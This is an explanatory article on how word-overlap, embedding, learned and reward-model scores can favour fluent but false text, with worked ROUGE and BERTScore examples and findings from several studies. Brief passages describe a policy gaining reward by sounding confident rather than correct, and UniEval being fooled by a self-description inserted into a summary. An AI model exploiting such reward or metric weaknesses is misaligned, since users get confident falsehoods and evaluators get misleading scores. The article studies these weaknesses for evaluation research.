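# Why automatic metrics and reward models miss factual errors and hallucination

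## What the scores are and what counts as a factual error

Automatic evaluation uses one program to score the quality of text written by another. Human graders are slow and expensive, so developers of summarisers, translation systems and chatbots rely heavily on these scores. They use them for evaluation (ranking systems on a test set), selection (choosing one of several outputs to show the user) and training (adjusting the language model so that its outputs score higher).

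Any of these scores can be high for a fluent text that contains false claims. Such claims are usually called hallucinations, meaning content that the source document does not support or, where there is no source, content that the model made up. Whether a hallucination lowers a score depends on what the score compares.

### Four kinds of score

In an invented example, the source is a news story: "Northfield council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Lane library in March, after a surveyor put the cost of a new roof at £2.1 million." A summariser condenses it to "The council will close the Mill Lane library in March." An editor who has not seen that summary writes "Mill Lane library to shut in March over roof bill", which serves as the reference, a human-written model answer.

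A word-overlap score counts the words and short runs of words that the output and the reference share, and gives a figure between 0 and 1 (papers often print it as a percentage). ROUGE, the standard score in summarisation, is essentially the share of words or phrases that match, and BLEU is a similar score for translation. Both compare the output with the reference, as *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021) notes, so the calculation doesn't include the news story itself. Developers use these scores mostly for evaluation.

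An embedding score compares the same two texts and is also used mostly for evaluation. A neural network first turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers called an embedding, which depends on the surrounding words and tends to be close to the embeddings of words with similar uses. BERTScore is the best-known embedding score. As *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) explains, it measures how close the embedding of each token in the output is to that of each token in the reference, whereas ROUGE requires an exact match. "Close" and "shut" are different words, but their embeddings can still match well.

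Source-checking metrics compare the summary with the news story instead of a reference, and estimate how well the story supports it. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, sort these metrics by method. Some generate questions and compare the answers found in the summary and the source. Others estimate entailment, which means whether one text must be true if another is. The rest are models trained specially for the task and LLM judges, which are general language models prompted to give a score. These metrics can also be used to choose between summaries. Maynez and colleagues took four systems' summaries of each article and kept the one that the article most probably entailed. They also point out that a system can get a top score by copying the first sentence of a document, because the document entails it.

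A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, usually on no fixed scale. It has no reference to compare with, and it has a source only if the prompt contains one. It is trained on preference pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt with a label saying which one a person or another program chose. Training pushes the chosen response's number above the other's. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists the uses of reward models as filtering data, steering reinforcement learning, and best-of-n selection, in which a model writes n responses and the program keeps the one with the highest reward. Best-of-n applies the reward only at test time, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) explains, and does not change the language model. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, called the policy, so that it produces high-scoring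 kinds of response more often.

None of the four compares the output with the actual state of the world. A reward model or an LLM judge can draw on facts it learned in training, but the basic procedure doesn't check claims against any outside source. A false claim affects the overlap and embedding scores only to the extent that it makes the output's words, or their embeddings, differ from those of the reference.

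### Faithful is one thing, true is another

A claim is faithful if the source supports it and factual if it is true of the world, and it can be either one without the other. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a document states that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars, and a user asks where the Games took place according to the document. The faithful answer is "Mars", even though it is false. "Paris" is true, but the document doesn't support it. A perfect source-checking metric would score "Mars" higher, while a person labelling preference pairs in a hurry might well choose "Paris".

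Which answer counts as an error depends on the task, and people who report hallucination rates do not always say which task they mean. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that every test of hallucination assumes a "reference world" that determines what is true, a view of how much of that world the model can see, and a rule for resolving conflicts, such as letting the document override general knowledge. The test measures faithfulness if the reference world is the source document, and factuality if it is the real world. A claim that some technique cuts hallucination by 40% has no definite meaning until these assumptions are stated.

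When there is a source, Maynez and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresents material in the source and extrinsic if it adds material that the source does not contain. Their example is a news article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One system's summary mentions "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". This is an intrinsic hallucination, because the article mentions both Khan and the office but describes him as Goldsmith's likely Labour rival. Another system writes that the election is in 2016, a year the article never gives. This is an extrinsic hallucination, although it is true. The journalist's reference summary also contains "2016", so including it raises the system's word-overlap score but counts against the system in a strict source check.

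The line between intrinsic and extrinsic errors differs slightly between papers. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*, call an error intrinsic if the source contradicts it and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. This usually gives the same classification as Maynez and colleagues' definition. But one summary calls Goldsmith a "former London mayoral candidate", which the article does not confirm. Maynez and colleagues class the phrase as intrinsic because it misuses the article's own terms, whereas under Huang, Feng and colleagues' definition it is extrinsic if nothing in the article contradicts it.

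For chatbots that answer without any document, Bang and colleagues define extrinsic hallucination as conflict with the model's training data. By this definition, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is out of date but not hallucinating if it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host. This is reasonable to measure, but it differs from factual accuracy. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) warns that differences in results across hallucination benchmarks partly reflect different definitions.

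### Testing whether a score responds to errors

The traditional test of a metric is how well its scores correlate with human judgements. Annotators mark the errors in hundreds or thousands of outputs, the researcher runs the metric on the same outputs, and a correlation coefficient measures how closely the two sets of marks are related, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no relation. Pearson's coefficient uses the values themselves, while Spearman's uses only their rank order. Huang and colleagues observe that coefficients from different papers are hard to compare because annotation schemes vary and groups of annotators disagree.

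A worse problem is that outputs differ in many ways at once. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) describe this for reward models in *RATE*. Suppose somebody wants to know how a reward model responds to negative sentiment, but the negative texts in the data also have more typos. The difference in average reward between negative and positive texts then includes the effect of the typos, and it can be large even if sentiment has no effect. Similarly, if weak summarisers both write clumsily and make factual errors, a metric that responds only to clumsiness will correlate with factual accuracy.

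The usual test for a reward model is its accuracy on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one correct and one incorrect. Accuracy is how often the model scores the correct response higher. Guessing gets 50%, or 25% in most of Malik and colleagues' benchmark, where one response in four is correct. Accuracy is easy to interpret, but it ignores the margin, so a win by 0.001 counts the same as a win by 1. Two responses written separately will also normally differ in length and phrasing, so the correct one may score higher for reasons unrelated to the fact being tested.

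Malik and colleagues do count the margin in one part of their benchmark, for questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. There a reward model gets credit for scoring every right answer above every wrong one, and for keeping the gap between right and wrong answers wider than the spread among the right ones. A reward model that scores "red" far above "green" loses credit even if it scores both above "brown".

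The two texts in a minimal pair differ in only one fact, so any change in the score comes from that fact. In *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021) change "Cameron is the director of Titanic" to "Kate is the director of Titanic" and check whether the score drops. In *GO FIGURE*, Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) insert up to three errors into a reference summary and check whether the score falls as errors are added.

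A drop of 0.10 in a score means little unless we know what else moves the score by that much. The other half of the design is therefore the fact-preserving edit, which changes wording, length or tone but leaves every claim the same. For example, Sai and colleagues replace "delicious" with "tasty" and "2 hours" with "two hours", and the score should not fall. Ramprasad and Wallace apply both kinds of change to the same summaries, comparing human corrections of a factual error with paraphrases and simplifications by GPT-4.

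Here is the library summary again, with scores from two imaginary metrics.

| Summary | Metric A | Metric B |
|---|---|---|
| "The council will close the Mill Lane library in March." | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| "The council will close the Mill Lane library in May." | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| "In March the Mill Lane library is to shut, the council has decided." | 0.80 | 0.57 |

Judged by the error alone, metric B looks better. The wrong month costs 0.10 on B and only 0.04 on A, and both metrics pass the minimal-pair test. The harmless rewording, however, costs 0.02 on A and 0.25 on B. Now let two systems compete, one that wrote the false "May" sentence and one that wrote the true sentence in fresh words. Metric A puts the true one ahead, 0.80 to 0.78. Metric B prefers the false one, 0.72 to 0.57, in spite of its larger response to the error. **A score can fall every time somebody inserts an error and still be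 useless for choosing between texts, if wording, length or tone moves it more.**

An edit can also raise a score. If a more confident tone adds 0.3 to a response's reward and a wrong date subtracts 0.1, a confident response with the wrong date scores 0.2 higher than a plain, correct one. A policy trained on this reward gains more by sounding confident than by getting the date right.

The effect of a factual error or a rewording on a score depends partly on how many words it changes. Swapping a month changes one word, while a paraphrase may change two words or all of them. A fair comparison of the two effects therefore uses rewordings about as large as the differences between the texts that the score will rank in practice. Averages can also mislead, because a rewording that raises the scores of half the texts by 0.2 and lowers the rest by 0.2 has an average effect of zero but can still reverse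 many individual comparisons.

Researchers now often use a language model to make the edits. Ramprasad and Wallace acknowledge that GPT-4 may occasionally have introduced a factual change into a rewrite that should have had none, though they think such cases are rare. Reber and colleagues worry instead that a model told to change one quality of a text will also fix typos or adjust the length, and that these changes will affect the score. They therefore have the model change the quality and then change it back, and they compare the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so that both texts have been through the same incidental editing.

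This works if the side effects are the same in both directions of the rewrite and add to the reward without interacting with the quality being tested. The first condition seems less likely to hold for facts than for typos, because a model inserting a factual error may add detail to make it plausible, which isn't needed when removing one.

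## Word-overlap scores

Word-overlap scores are the easiest to test with minimal pairs and fact-preserving edits, because they can be calculated by hand. ROUGE has several versions, of which papers usually report ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L.

### The formulas

ROUGE-1 compares single words and ROUGE-2 compares pairs of adjacent words. The general term for a run of n adjacent words is an n-gram. Let M be the number of n-grams that the output and the reference share. A repeated n-gram counts only as often as it occurs in the text with fewer copies of it. Then

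$$P = \frac{M}{\text{n-grams in the output}} \qquad R = \frac{M}{\text{n-grams in the reference}} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision is the share of the output's n-grams that match the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's n-grams that appear in the output. F1 is their harmonic mean, which equals twice the number of matching n-grams divided by the total number of n-grams in the two texts.

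For ROUGE-L, M is the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The denominators are the word counts of the two texts. Standard programs ignore capitalization and punctuation, and many can also strip word endings so that "rejects" matches "rejected".

BLEU, the translation score, uses only precision. It takes the geometric mean of the precisions for runs of one, two, three and four words, and lowers the result if the translations are shorter than the references. As Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) explain in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, BLEU pools the counts over a whole test set instead of averaging scores for single sentences, and it can use several references at once.

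$$\text{BLEU} = B\,(p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad B = 1 \text{ if } c \ge r, \text{ otherwise } e^{1-r/c}$$

Here c is the total length of the translations, and r is the total length of the references, counting only the reference closest in length to each translated sentence.

### A false sentence and a true one

Suppose the reference is "the court rejected the appeal on Tuesday", and a system writes "the court granted the appeal on Tuesday". Both sentences have seven words and six of them match, so word-level precision, recall and F1 are all 6/7, or 0.857. Each sentence has six pairs of adjacent words. Two of the system's pairs, "court granted" and "granted the", are not in the reference, so ROUGE-2 is 4/6, or 0.667. The longest common subsequence is the sentence without its verb, so ROUGE-L is also 6/7.

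A second system writes "judges dismissed the challenge on Tuesday", which is true. Only three of its six words, "the", "on" and "Tuesday", match the reference. Precision is 3/6, recall is 3/7 and F1 is 6/13, or 0.462. "On Tuesday" is the only matching pair, out of five in the output and six in the reference, so ROUGE-2 is 2/11, or 0.182. The three matching words appear in the same order in both sentences, so ROUGE-L is also 0.462.

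| Output | True? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the court granted the appeal on Tuesday" | No | 0.857 | 0.667 | 0.857 |
| "the court dismissed the appeal on Tuesday" | Yes | 0.857 | 0.667 | 0.857 |
| "judges dismissed the challenge on Tuesday" | Yes | 0.462 | 0.182 | 0.462 |

The false verb lowers the ROUGE-1 score by 0.143 from a perfect 1, while the full rewording lowers it by 0.538, nearly four times as much. The middle row is a fairer comparison with the false sentence because it also changes just one word. Its correct synonym gets the same score as the false verb, which means the exact opposite. BLEU also scores the false sentence above the reworded true one, giving the first 0.489 and the second zero. The reworded sentence gets zero because it shares no run of three words with the reference, and such zeros are one reason to calculate BLEU over a whole test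 set.

Some errors lower the score even less than a wrong verb does. If the reference is "the council sued the developer" and the output is "the developer sued the council", ROUGE-1 is a perfect 1 because the words are the same. ROUGE-2 falls to 0.75 and ROUGE-L to 0.6, because they depend on word order. If the reference is "the drug did not reduce deaths" and the output leaves out "not", ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L are both 0.909, and every word in the output matches the reference.

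### One wrong word in a longer text

The court sentence is short, so one word is a large part of it. Take an output of n words that is identical to the reference except for one word in the interior, where the new word occurs nowhere in the reference. One word out of n fails to match, so ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L are both

$$\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The text has n − 1 pairs of adjacent words. An interior word belongs to two of them, one with the word before it and one with the word after, and both fail to match. That leaves n − 3 matching pairs, so ROUGE-2 is

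$$\frac{n-3}{n-1}$$

With n = 7, these formulas give the court scores. For a 60-word summary, they give 0.983 and 0.966. Changing "rejected" to "granted" therefore lowers ROUGE-1 by 0.017, even though it makes the summary wrong about the one thing most readers want to know. When the output and reference are the same length, one substituted word can't lower ROUGE-1 by more than this, because it removes at most one match.

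A difference of 0.017 is small by the standards of the field. When Maynez and colleagues compared summarisers on 500 news articles, three systems had average ROUGE-1 scores of 0.300, 0.309 and 0.323, with no statistically significant differences between them. Those summaries were single sentences, so the comparison with a 60-word text is rough.

A longer summary dilutes the effect of a single synonym as much as that of a single false word, but the amount of rewording tends to grow with the text. A writer who rewords a fifth of a summary lowers its ROUGE-1 score by about 0.2, whether it has 60 words or 300. One false word lowers the score by 0.017 in the shorter summary and 0.003 in the longer one, so the rewording moves the score 12 times as much as the error in the shorter summary and 60 times as much in the longer one.

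### Where the fact gets lost

This happens partly because every word has equal weight. In the false court sentence, "the", "the" and "on" make up half of the six matches, and each counts as much as the verb that decides who won. One possible remedy is to give more weight to the words that carry facts. Papineni and colleagues tested a similar idea alongside BLEU, using a separate score that checks only whether the names in the reference also appear in the translation. But professional human translators agreed with each other on only about 80% of names when translating from Romance languages, and on around 60% for languages such as Arabic and Chinese. A score based on names would therefore mark down many correct translations, and it would still miss "granted" because that word isn't a name.

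Synonyms cause trouble for the same reason. A program that looks for identical words cannot detect whether two different words agree in meaning, so it counts "dismissed" and "granted" as equally wrong. METEOR, an overlap score that also accepts synonyms and words with the same stem, partly solves this. *Natural Language Generation in Healthcare* (2025), a review of 113 studies, found that 31 used it, fewer than half as many as used ROUGE. Accepting synonyms reduces the penalty for the true sentence, but "granted" still counts as only one wrong word out of seven.

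Using several references also helps, though perhaps less than expected. Suppose a second editor writes "judges dismissed the appeal on Tuesday", and the program keeps the higher of the two scores for each output. The reworded true sentence now differs from a reference by only one word, and its scores rise to 0.833, 0.6 and 0.833. The false sentence still scores higher on all three, because it also differs from a reference by only one word and that reference is longer. Translation researchers met the same problem a few years after BLEU appeared, when Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn argued in *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in MT Research* that a higher BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation.

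The remaining cause is that the calculation never uses the source, which would be a problem even if synonyms were handled perfectly. In the library example, the output "The council will close the Mill Lane library in March" has a ROUGE-1 of 0.5 against the editor's headline, "Mill Lane library to shut in March over roof bill". Replacing "the council" with "the mayor" would make the output false but leave ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L unchanged, because the headline does not mention who took the decision. References are short and leave out most of a document, so this class of errors is large.

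An output can also score well by repeating an unsupported claim from the reference, as Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026) point out in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*. The Goldsmith summary that mentions 2016, in Maynez and colleagues' study, is an extreme case. It refers to "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin's bid to become Labour's candidate" in that year's election, but there is no such MP and the party is wrong. The summary scores 0.424 on ROUGE-1, 0.258 on ROUGE-2 and 0.364 on ROUGE-L, all higher than the best system's averages over the study's 500 articles (0.384, 0.170 and 0.313). However, the highest-scoring of the five summaries printed for this article, at 0.667 on ROUGE-1, is accurate.

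### What ROUGE was built to measure

ROUGE stands for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation. "Gisting" means conveying the main points, and recall is the share of the reference's content that the summary covers. As its name suggests, ROUGE was meant to test whether a summariser had picked the right things to include.

Word overlap was a sensible measure for summarisers before neural networks, because most of them copied whole sentences or phrases from the source. *Assessment of Transformer-Based Encoder-Decoder Model for Human-Like Summarization* (Nair, Rao and Shankarmani, 2024) compares this to marking a page with a highlighter. A copied sentence can mislead out of context, but it rarely contradicts the source, for example by replacing "rejected" with "granted". Since copying kept summaries mostly faithful, evaluators were left to check whether the system had selected the right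 content. Word overlap with a reference summary is an easy way to check this, particularly if the reference also borrows its wording from the source.

Word-overlap scoring works less well when the reference doesn't reuse the article's words. Katwe and colleagues ran one summariser, BART, on 50 articles from each of two news collections. In both, about 97% of the words in its summaries came from the article. Its ROUGE-1 score was 0.393 on the collection whose references mostly reuse the article's words, and about half that, 0.203, on the other, whose references are one-sentence introductions that journalists wrote in their own words. The wording of the references can't explain the whole drop, because BART had been trained on the first collection and the lengths differ too.

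Papineni and colleagues, who introduced BLEU, wrote that its scores could not be expected to track adequacy (whether a translation conveys the meaning) and fluency separately, unless the two happened to go together. In early machine translation they often did, since a bad system usually did poorly on both. With modern language models they largely no longer go together, because the models write fluently whether or not the content is right. Maynez and colleagues report ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 as measures of informativeness and ROUGE-L as a measure of fluency, and use human annotators to judge faithfulness.

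### Where researchers still use them

In *NLG Evaluation*, a short history of the field, Reiter (2026) writes that by 2010 reviewers expected translation papers to report BLEU and summarisation papers to report ROUGE. He thinks comparison with a human reference no longer works well, because a language model's text can be as good as the reference or better.

Researchers still use word-overlap scores, although the conditions that led them to do so no longer hold. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 conference papers on text generation published between 2020 and 2025. BLEU appears in 81.5% of the translation papers, and ROUGE and BERTScore dominate automatic evaluation in summarisation. Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to older datasets, which usually supply a single reference, and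 to the speed and repeatability of counting words. Most papers now report other scores as well. But annotators who read 50 of the papers found that only 21% to 36% of the mentions of a metric specified which quality it was supposed to measure. The study's closing checklist warns researchers against using ROUGE to support claims about factual consistency.

Word-overlap scores are also common in specialist fields. The healthcare review found ROUGE in 74 of its 113 studies and BLEU in 60, and some studies relied on only one of the two. In a summary of a patient's notes, the one wrong word that lowers the score by 0.017 may be the name of a drug. For languages with little training data, *Overcoming Data Scarcity in Generative Language Modelling for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) found BLEU in 61% of papers and ROUGE, the second most common metric, in 9%.

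*STRUCTSURVEY* (2026) shows how easily word-overlap scores can be overinterpreted. Its system for writing survey papers raises ROUGE-1 recall from 0.419 to 0.448 and ROUGE-2 recall from 0.115 to 0.125 over an earlier system. Its outputs are also longer, so the paper checks how far length explains the gains, and finds that extra length correlates with extra F1 at 0.674 for ROUGE-1 and 0.394 for ROUGE-2. Precision hardly changes, which the paper takes to mean that the longer surveys contain no extraneous or off-topic material. Word precision can roughly support the claim about off-topic material, but it can't rule out invented claims, because a survey that credits a method to the wrong team uses the same vocabulary as one that credits the right team.

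Research on hallucination itself also relies on word-overlap scores. To test a program that detects hallucinated answers, researchers need to know which answers were wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that in question answering they mostly decide this with ROUGE, by comparing each answer with a reference answer. If the reference is "the capital of Australia is Canberra", the false answer "the capital of Australia is Sydney" has a ROUGE-L of 0.833, while the correct answer "Canberra" has 0.286, so any cut-off between those scores labels the false answer correct and the correct one a hallucination. When the paper replaced the ROUGE labels with labels from a language model that agreed better with human judgement, the measured performance of many detectors dropped sharply. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) found that ROUGE-L, BERTScore and a strict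 entailment test each mislabel answers in a different direction, so a detector's apparent weaknesses depend partly on which method produced the labels.

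## Embedding scores and metrics trained on human ratings

Word-overlap scores penalize a correct synonym as much as a false word. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, tried to fix this by comparing embeddings instead of spellings. In their example, where the reference is "people like foreign cars", BLEU and METEOR both score "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the one about imported cars means the same as the reference.

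### How BERTScore works

The program feeds the reference and the output separately into a neural network already trained on large amounts of text, and the network computes an embedding for each token. For English, Zhang and colleagues used RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, the network the score is named after.

The program then compares every token in the output with every token in the reference using cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. This is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In a step known as greedy matching, the program pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text, even if another token has the same match.

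Precision is the average similarity of these pairs over the tokens of the output, and recall is the average over the tokens of the reference. For a reference x and an output y,

$$P = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{y_j \in y}\max_{x_i \in x}\cos(x_i, y_j) \qquad R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{x_i \in x}\max_{y_j \in y}\cos(x_i, y_j)$$

where |x| and |y| are the numbers of tokens. F1 combines the two as it does in ROUGE. ROUGE-1 does almost the same calculation with a cruder similarity, which is 1 for identical words and 0 for all others.

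Raw scores tend to fall in a narrow range, so Zhang and colleagues also offer a rescaled version, (F₁ − b)/(1 − b), where b is the average score of random pairs of unrelated sentences. If b is 0.8, rescaling turns a drop of 0.01 into a drop of 0.05. This makes the scores easier to read but doesn't change any rankings, because the effect of a rewording is also multiplied by five.

### What one false word costs

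Take an output of n tokens that is identical to the reference except for one false token, and let s be the similarity between that token and the one it replaced. The other n − 1 tokens match almost perfectly (their embeddings shift slightly because their context has changed). Precision, recall and F1 therefore all fall by about

$$\frac{1-s}{n}$$

If n = 20 and s = 0.8, a value chosen for illustration, the drop is 0.01, while ROUGE-1 falls by 0.05 for the same error.

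The similarity is often high because networks like BERT learn by predicting hidden words from the words around them. Most months fit "the library will close in ___", so the embeddings of "March" and "May" end up close together. The same goes for many names, numbers and opposites. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier experiments in which networks of this type responded weakly to negation and to changes of name. Leaving out "not" can have an especially small effect on the score, because every remaining token still has its counterpart in the reference and mainly recall falls.

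Rewording also lowers BERTScore less than it lowers ROUGE, so BERTScore could still rank texts better. The table uses the earlier court example, with the reference "the court rejected the appeal on Tuesday". Its scores are based on assumed similarities of 0.8 between "granted" and "rejected", 0.9 between each synonym and the word it replaces, and 1 between identical words.

| Output | True? | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore F1 (illustration) |
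|---|---|---|---|
| "the court granted the appeal on Tuesday" | No | 0.857 | 0.971 |
| "the court dismissed the appeal on Tuesday" | Yes | 0.857 | 0.986 |
| "judges dismissed the challenge on Tuesday" | Yes | 0.462 | 0.954 |

BERTScore ranks the correct synonym above the false verb, which ROUGE can't do. It also reduces the false sentence's lead over the fully reworded one from 0.395 to about 0.018. But the false sentence still scores higher, because the reworded sentence's three small mismatches lower its score more than one larger mismatch lowers the false sentence's. On these assumptions, the reworded sentence scores higher only if its synonyms have a similarity of about 0.94 or more.

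BERTScore has an optional setting that gives rare tokens more weight. This should help when the false word is an unusual name, but it also raises the penalty for rewording, because words like "judges" and "dismissed" are rarer than "the" too. When Zhang and colleagues compared translation systems' scores with human ratings, the setting changed the correlation by at most 0.006, except in translation to and from Turkish, where it helped more.

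Word order has some effect on BERTScore because its embeddings depend on context. "The council sued the developer" and "the developer sued the council" have the same ROUGE-1 score but slightly different embeddings. Zhang and colleagues also found BERTScore more robust than other metrics on PAWS, a collection of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning.

### Learning from human ratings

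BERTScore uses a general-purpose network that was not trained to judge quality. An obvious next step is to train the network on human ratings, in the hope that it learns which differences matter to people.

*BLEURT* (2020) trains a version of BERT to predict how people would rate a text, given a reference. Human ratings are scarce, so its developers first trained it on altered sentences from Wikipedia, about 1.8 million examples according to *MISMATCH* (2023). They made these by dropping words, having BERT fill in blanks, or translating a sentence into another language and back (*Evaluation of Question Answering Systems*, 2022). The model learned to predict several properties of each original sentence and its altered version, including their BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore values and whether one entails the other. As explained earlier, those three scores respond weakly to a false word, so this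 training may have passed some of that weakness on to BLEURT, though learning to predict entailment should work against that.

COMET scores only translations, using the source as well as a reference. A multilingual network computes embeddings for the tokens of the source, the output and the reference. *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020) explains that a pooling step then combines each text's embeddings into a single vector, and a second network turns the three vectors into a score. In *COMET* (2020), Rei, Stewart and colleagues trained separate versions on three kinds of human judgement: ratings of overall quality, the amount of editing a translation needed, and annotations that mark each error and its severity.

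Training of this sort gives little weight to rare errors. Suppose the network learns by minimising the average squared difference between its scores and the human ones. If a share q of the training translations contain a wrong number, and raters take off d points for it, a network that never responds to wrong numbers adds only

$$q\,d^2$$

to that average. With q = 0.01 and d = 0.5, this is 0.0025. Developers usually standardise the ratings to have a variance of 1, so learning about numbers would remove a quarter of one per cent of what there is to explain. The network gains far more by learning to recognise clumsy or garbled translations. It gains even less from numbers if raters sometimes overlook them, as people reading quickly probably do.

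### Letting COMET choose the translation

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used COMET to choose between translations and counted the errors in the winners. In their version of minimum Bayes risk decoding, a translation system writes 100 translations of a sentence. The program scores each of them with the other translations standing in for references, and keeps the one with the highest average. If x is the source, C is the set of translations and u is the metric, the winner is

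$$\hat{y} = \underset{h \in C}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{h' \in C} u(x, h, h')$$

If most of the 100 translations contain the right number, a metric that responds strongly to numbers will score the others lower. Amrhein and Sennrich ran the procedure on about 1,000 sentences in each direction between German and English. They used two versions of COMET and, for comparison, BLEU and chrF++, an overlap score based mainly on short runs of characters. One German sentence said that the musician Green left his band in 1970. The translation chosen using chrF++ kept the year, but the one chosen using COMET changed it to 1980.

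Excluding false alarms, such as "15" written as "fifteen", 4.4% of the numbers were wrong with BLEU and 4.6% with chrF++, compared with 7.2% for the COMET version trained on overall ratings and 16.6% for the one trained on error annotations. The last result is surprising because annotators who mark individual errors might be expected to catch more wrong numbers. For people's names, the first version of COMET was clearly worse than BLEU for translation into German but about as good for translation into English.

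The 100 translations are random samples and many are poor, which may have made them unusually hard for COMET to score. Amrhein and Sennrich therefore also made minimal pairs by changing a number, a name or an ordinary noun in a human translation, and measured how each change affected the translation's average score. The table gives the results for the COMET version trained on overall ratings.

| Change to the human translation | German to English | English to German |
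|---|---|---|
| Replace a number with another number | −0.064 | −0.040 |
| Replace a name with another name | −0.122 | −0.103 |
| Replace a noun with another noun | −0.320 | −0.347 |
| Replace the whole text with an unrelated sentence | −1.277 | −1.560 |

A wrong noun lowered the score five to nine times as much as a wrong number, probably because a random noun often produces nonsense, while a different number leaves a sensible but false sentence. Using proper human references roughly doubled the penalty for a wrong number, but the penalty for a wrong noun was still more than four times as large. BLEU showed the opposite pattern and penalized wrong numbers and names more than wrong nouns. Amrhein and Sennrich suggest this is because nouns have many possible translations, so the original noun often doesn't match the reference even before it is changed.

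Each sentence in the study also had a second acceptable human translation, and replacing one with the other is close to a fact-preserving edit. **This swap changed the COMET score by 0.111 on average, about two to three times as much as a wrong number did.** The comparison is slightly loose because 0.111 is the average size of the changes regardless of direction, while the table's figures are averages in which rises and falls offset each other.

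This helps to explain why COMET had done well in a 2021 competition between metrics, where it usually scored a correct human translation above one with swapped numbers. A metric can pass such a test even if it penalizes the error only slightly.

Amrhein and Sennrich then tried to repair COMET by adding about 61,000 translations with altered numbers and names, and lower ratings, to its 640,000 training examples. With the largest of three penalties, the average response to a changed number rose from 0.037 to 0.393, slightly more than the response to a changed noun. But when they used the retrained metric to choose translations, the chosen translations still contained more wrong numbers and names than those chosen with the better of the two overlap scores in each comparison. Increasing the share of altered examples beyond 10% made things worse, perhaps because the network then had too few correct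 examples for contrast. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the underlying network learns nearly identical embeddings for different numbers before COMET's training begins, and that later training does not easily separate them.

The retrained COMET's correlation with human ratings differed from the original's by only 0.006 on average. Researchers normally compare metrics by this correlation, and it barely reflected a tenfold change in how COMET responds to wrong numbers.

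### Damaged texts that keep their score

He and colleagues looked for weaknesses in a wider range of metrics by damaging human-written summaries and translations in 18 ways, including removing articles, negating sentences and swapping names. A metric failed if its average score did not fall as the damage increased. Most metrics passed most of the tests, and none of the listed failures involved negation or swapped names. This is evidence that the metrics respond to such errors, but even a tiny fall counted as a pass. BLEU passed all the translation tests even though it agrees less well with human ratings than newer metrics do.

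The clearest failure involving meaning came from COMET-QE, a version of COMET that compares the translation with the source, without a reference. He et al. used a language model to replace words one at a time with others that fit the context, which kept the sentence fluent but gradually changed its meaning. When "A security service monitors the curfew" became "The security force enforced the laws", the score rose by 3%. In another sentence, "the State government" became "the federal government" and the blame it received also changed, but the score rose by 19%. COMET-QE also scored untranslated German text slightly above human translations into English (0.126 against 0.114).

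BERTScore failed a test in which He and colleagues cut off the ends of summaries. Recall fell because information was missing, but precision rose enough to offset the drop, so F1 alone would not show the loss. Precision probably rose because different summaries of the same article agree more in their openings than in their endings.

UniEval scores a summary by the probability that a language model assigns to "yes" when given yes-or-no questions about it. He et al. tested it on a text that contained no news, only a statement that it was a coherent, consistent and relevant summary. The text scored 0.857 for consistency with the article, against 0.859 for human-written summaries. Summaries of unrelated articles scored 0.044, but adding the same statement to the beginning raised their score to 0.348. Developers can catch this particular trick by also checking ROUGE, because the statement shares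 few words with the reference summary.

These tests used artificially damaged text, some of it more heavily damaged than anything a modern system would write. He and colleagues also list factuality among the qualities they did not cover.

### Hallucinated translations and newer metrics

A translation system sometimes produces a fluent sentence that has nothing to do with the source. Amrhein and Sennrich imitated this with unrelated sentences, which COMET penalized far more than any other error they tested, and at least 20 times as much as a wrong number. Complete hallucinations seem fairly easy to detect when there is a reference to compare against. A translation that is accurate except for one invented clause is probably harder to detect, because most of it still matches the reference.

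Researchers now test such cases with challenge sets. These pair a good translation with one that contains a known error, to check whether the metric scores the good one higher. Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022) built one called *ACES*, which covers 68 kinds of problem, from changed characters to errors that only someone with world knowledge would notice. They advise developers to combine metrics with different strengths, and to rely more on the source and less on surface overlap with the reference. The set was also part of the following year's competition (*ACES*, 2023).

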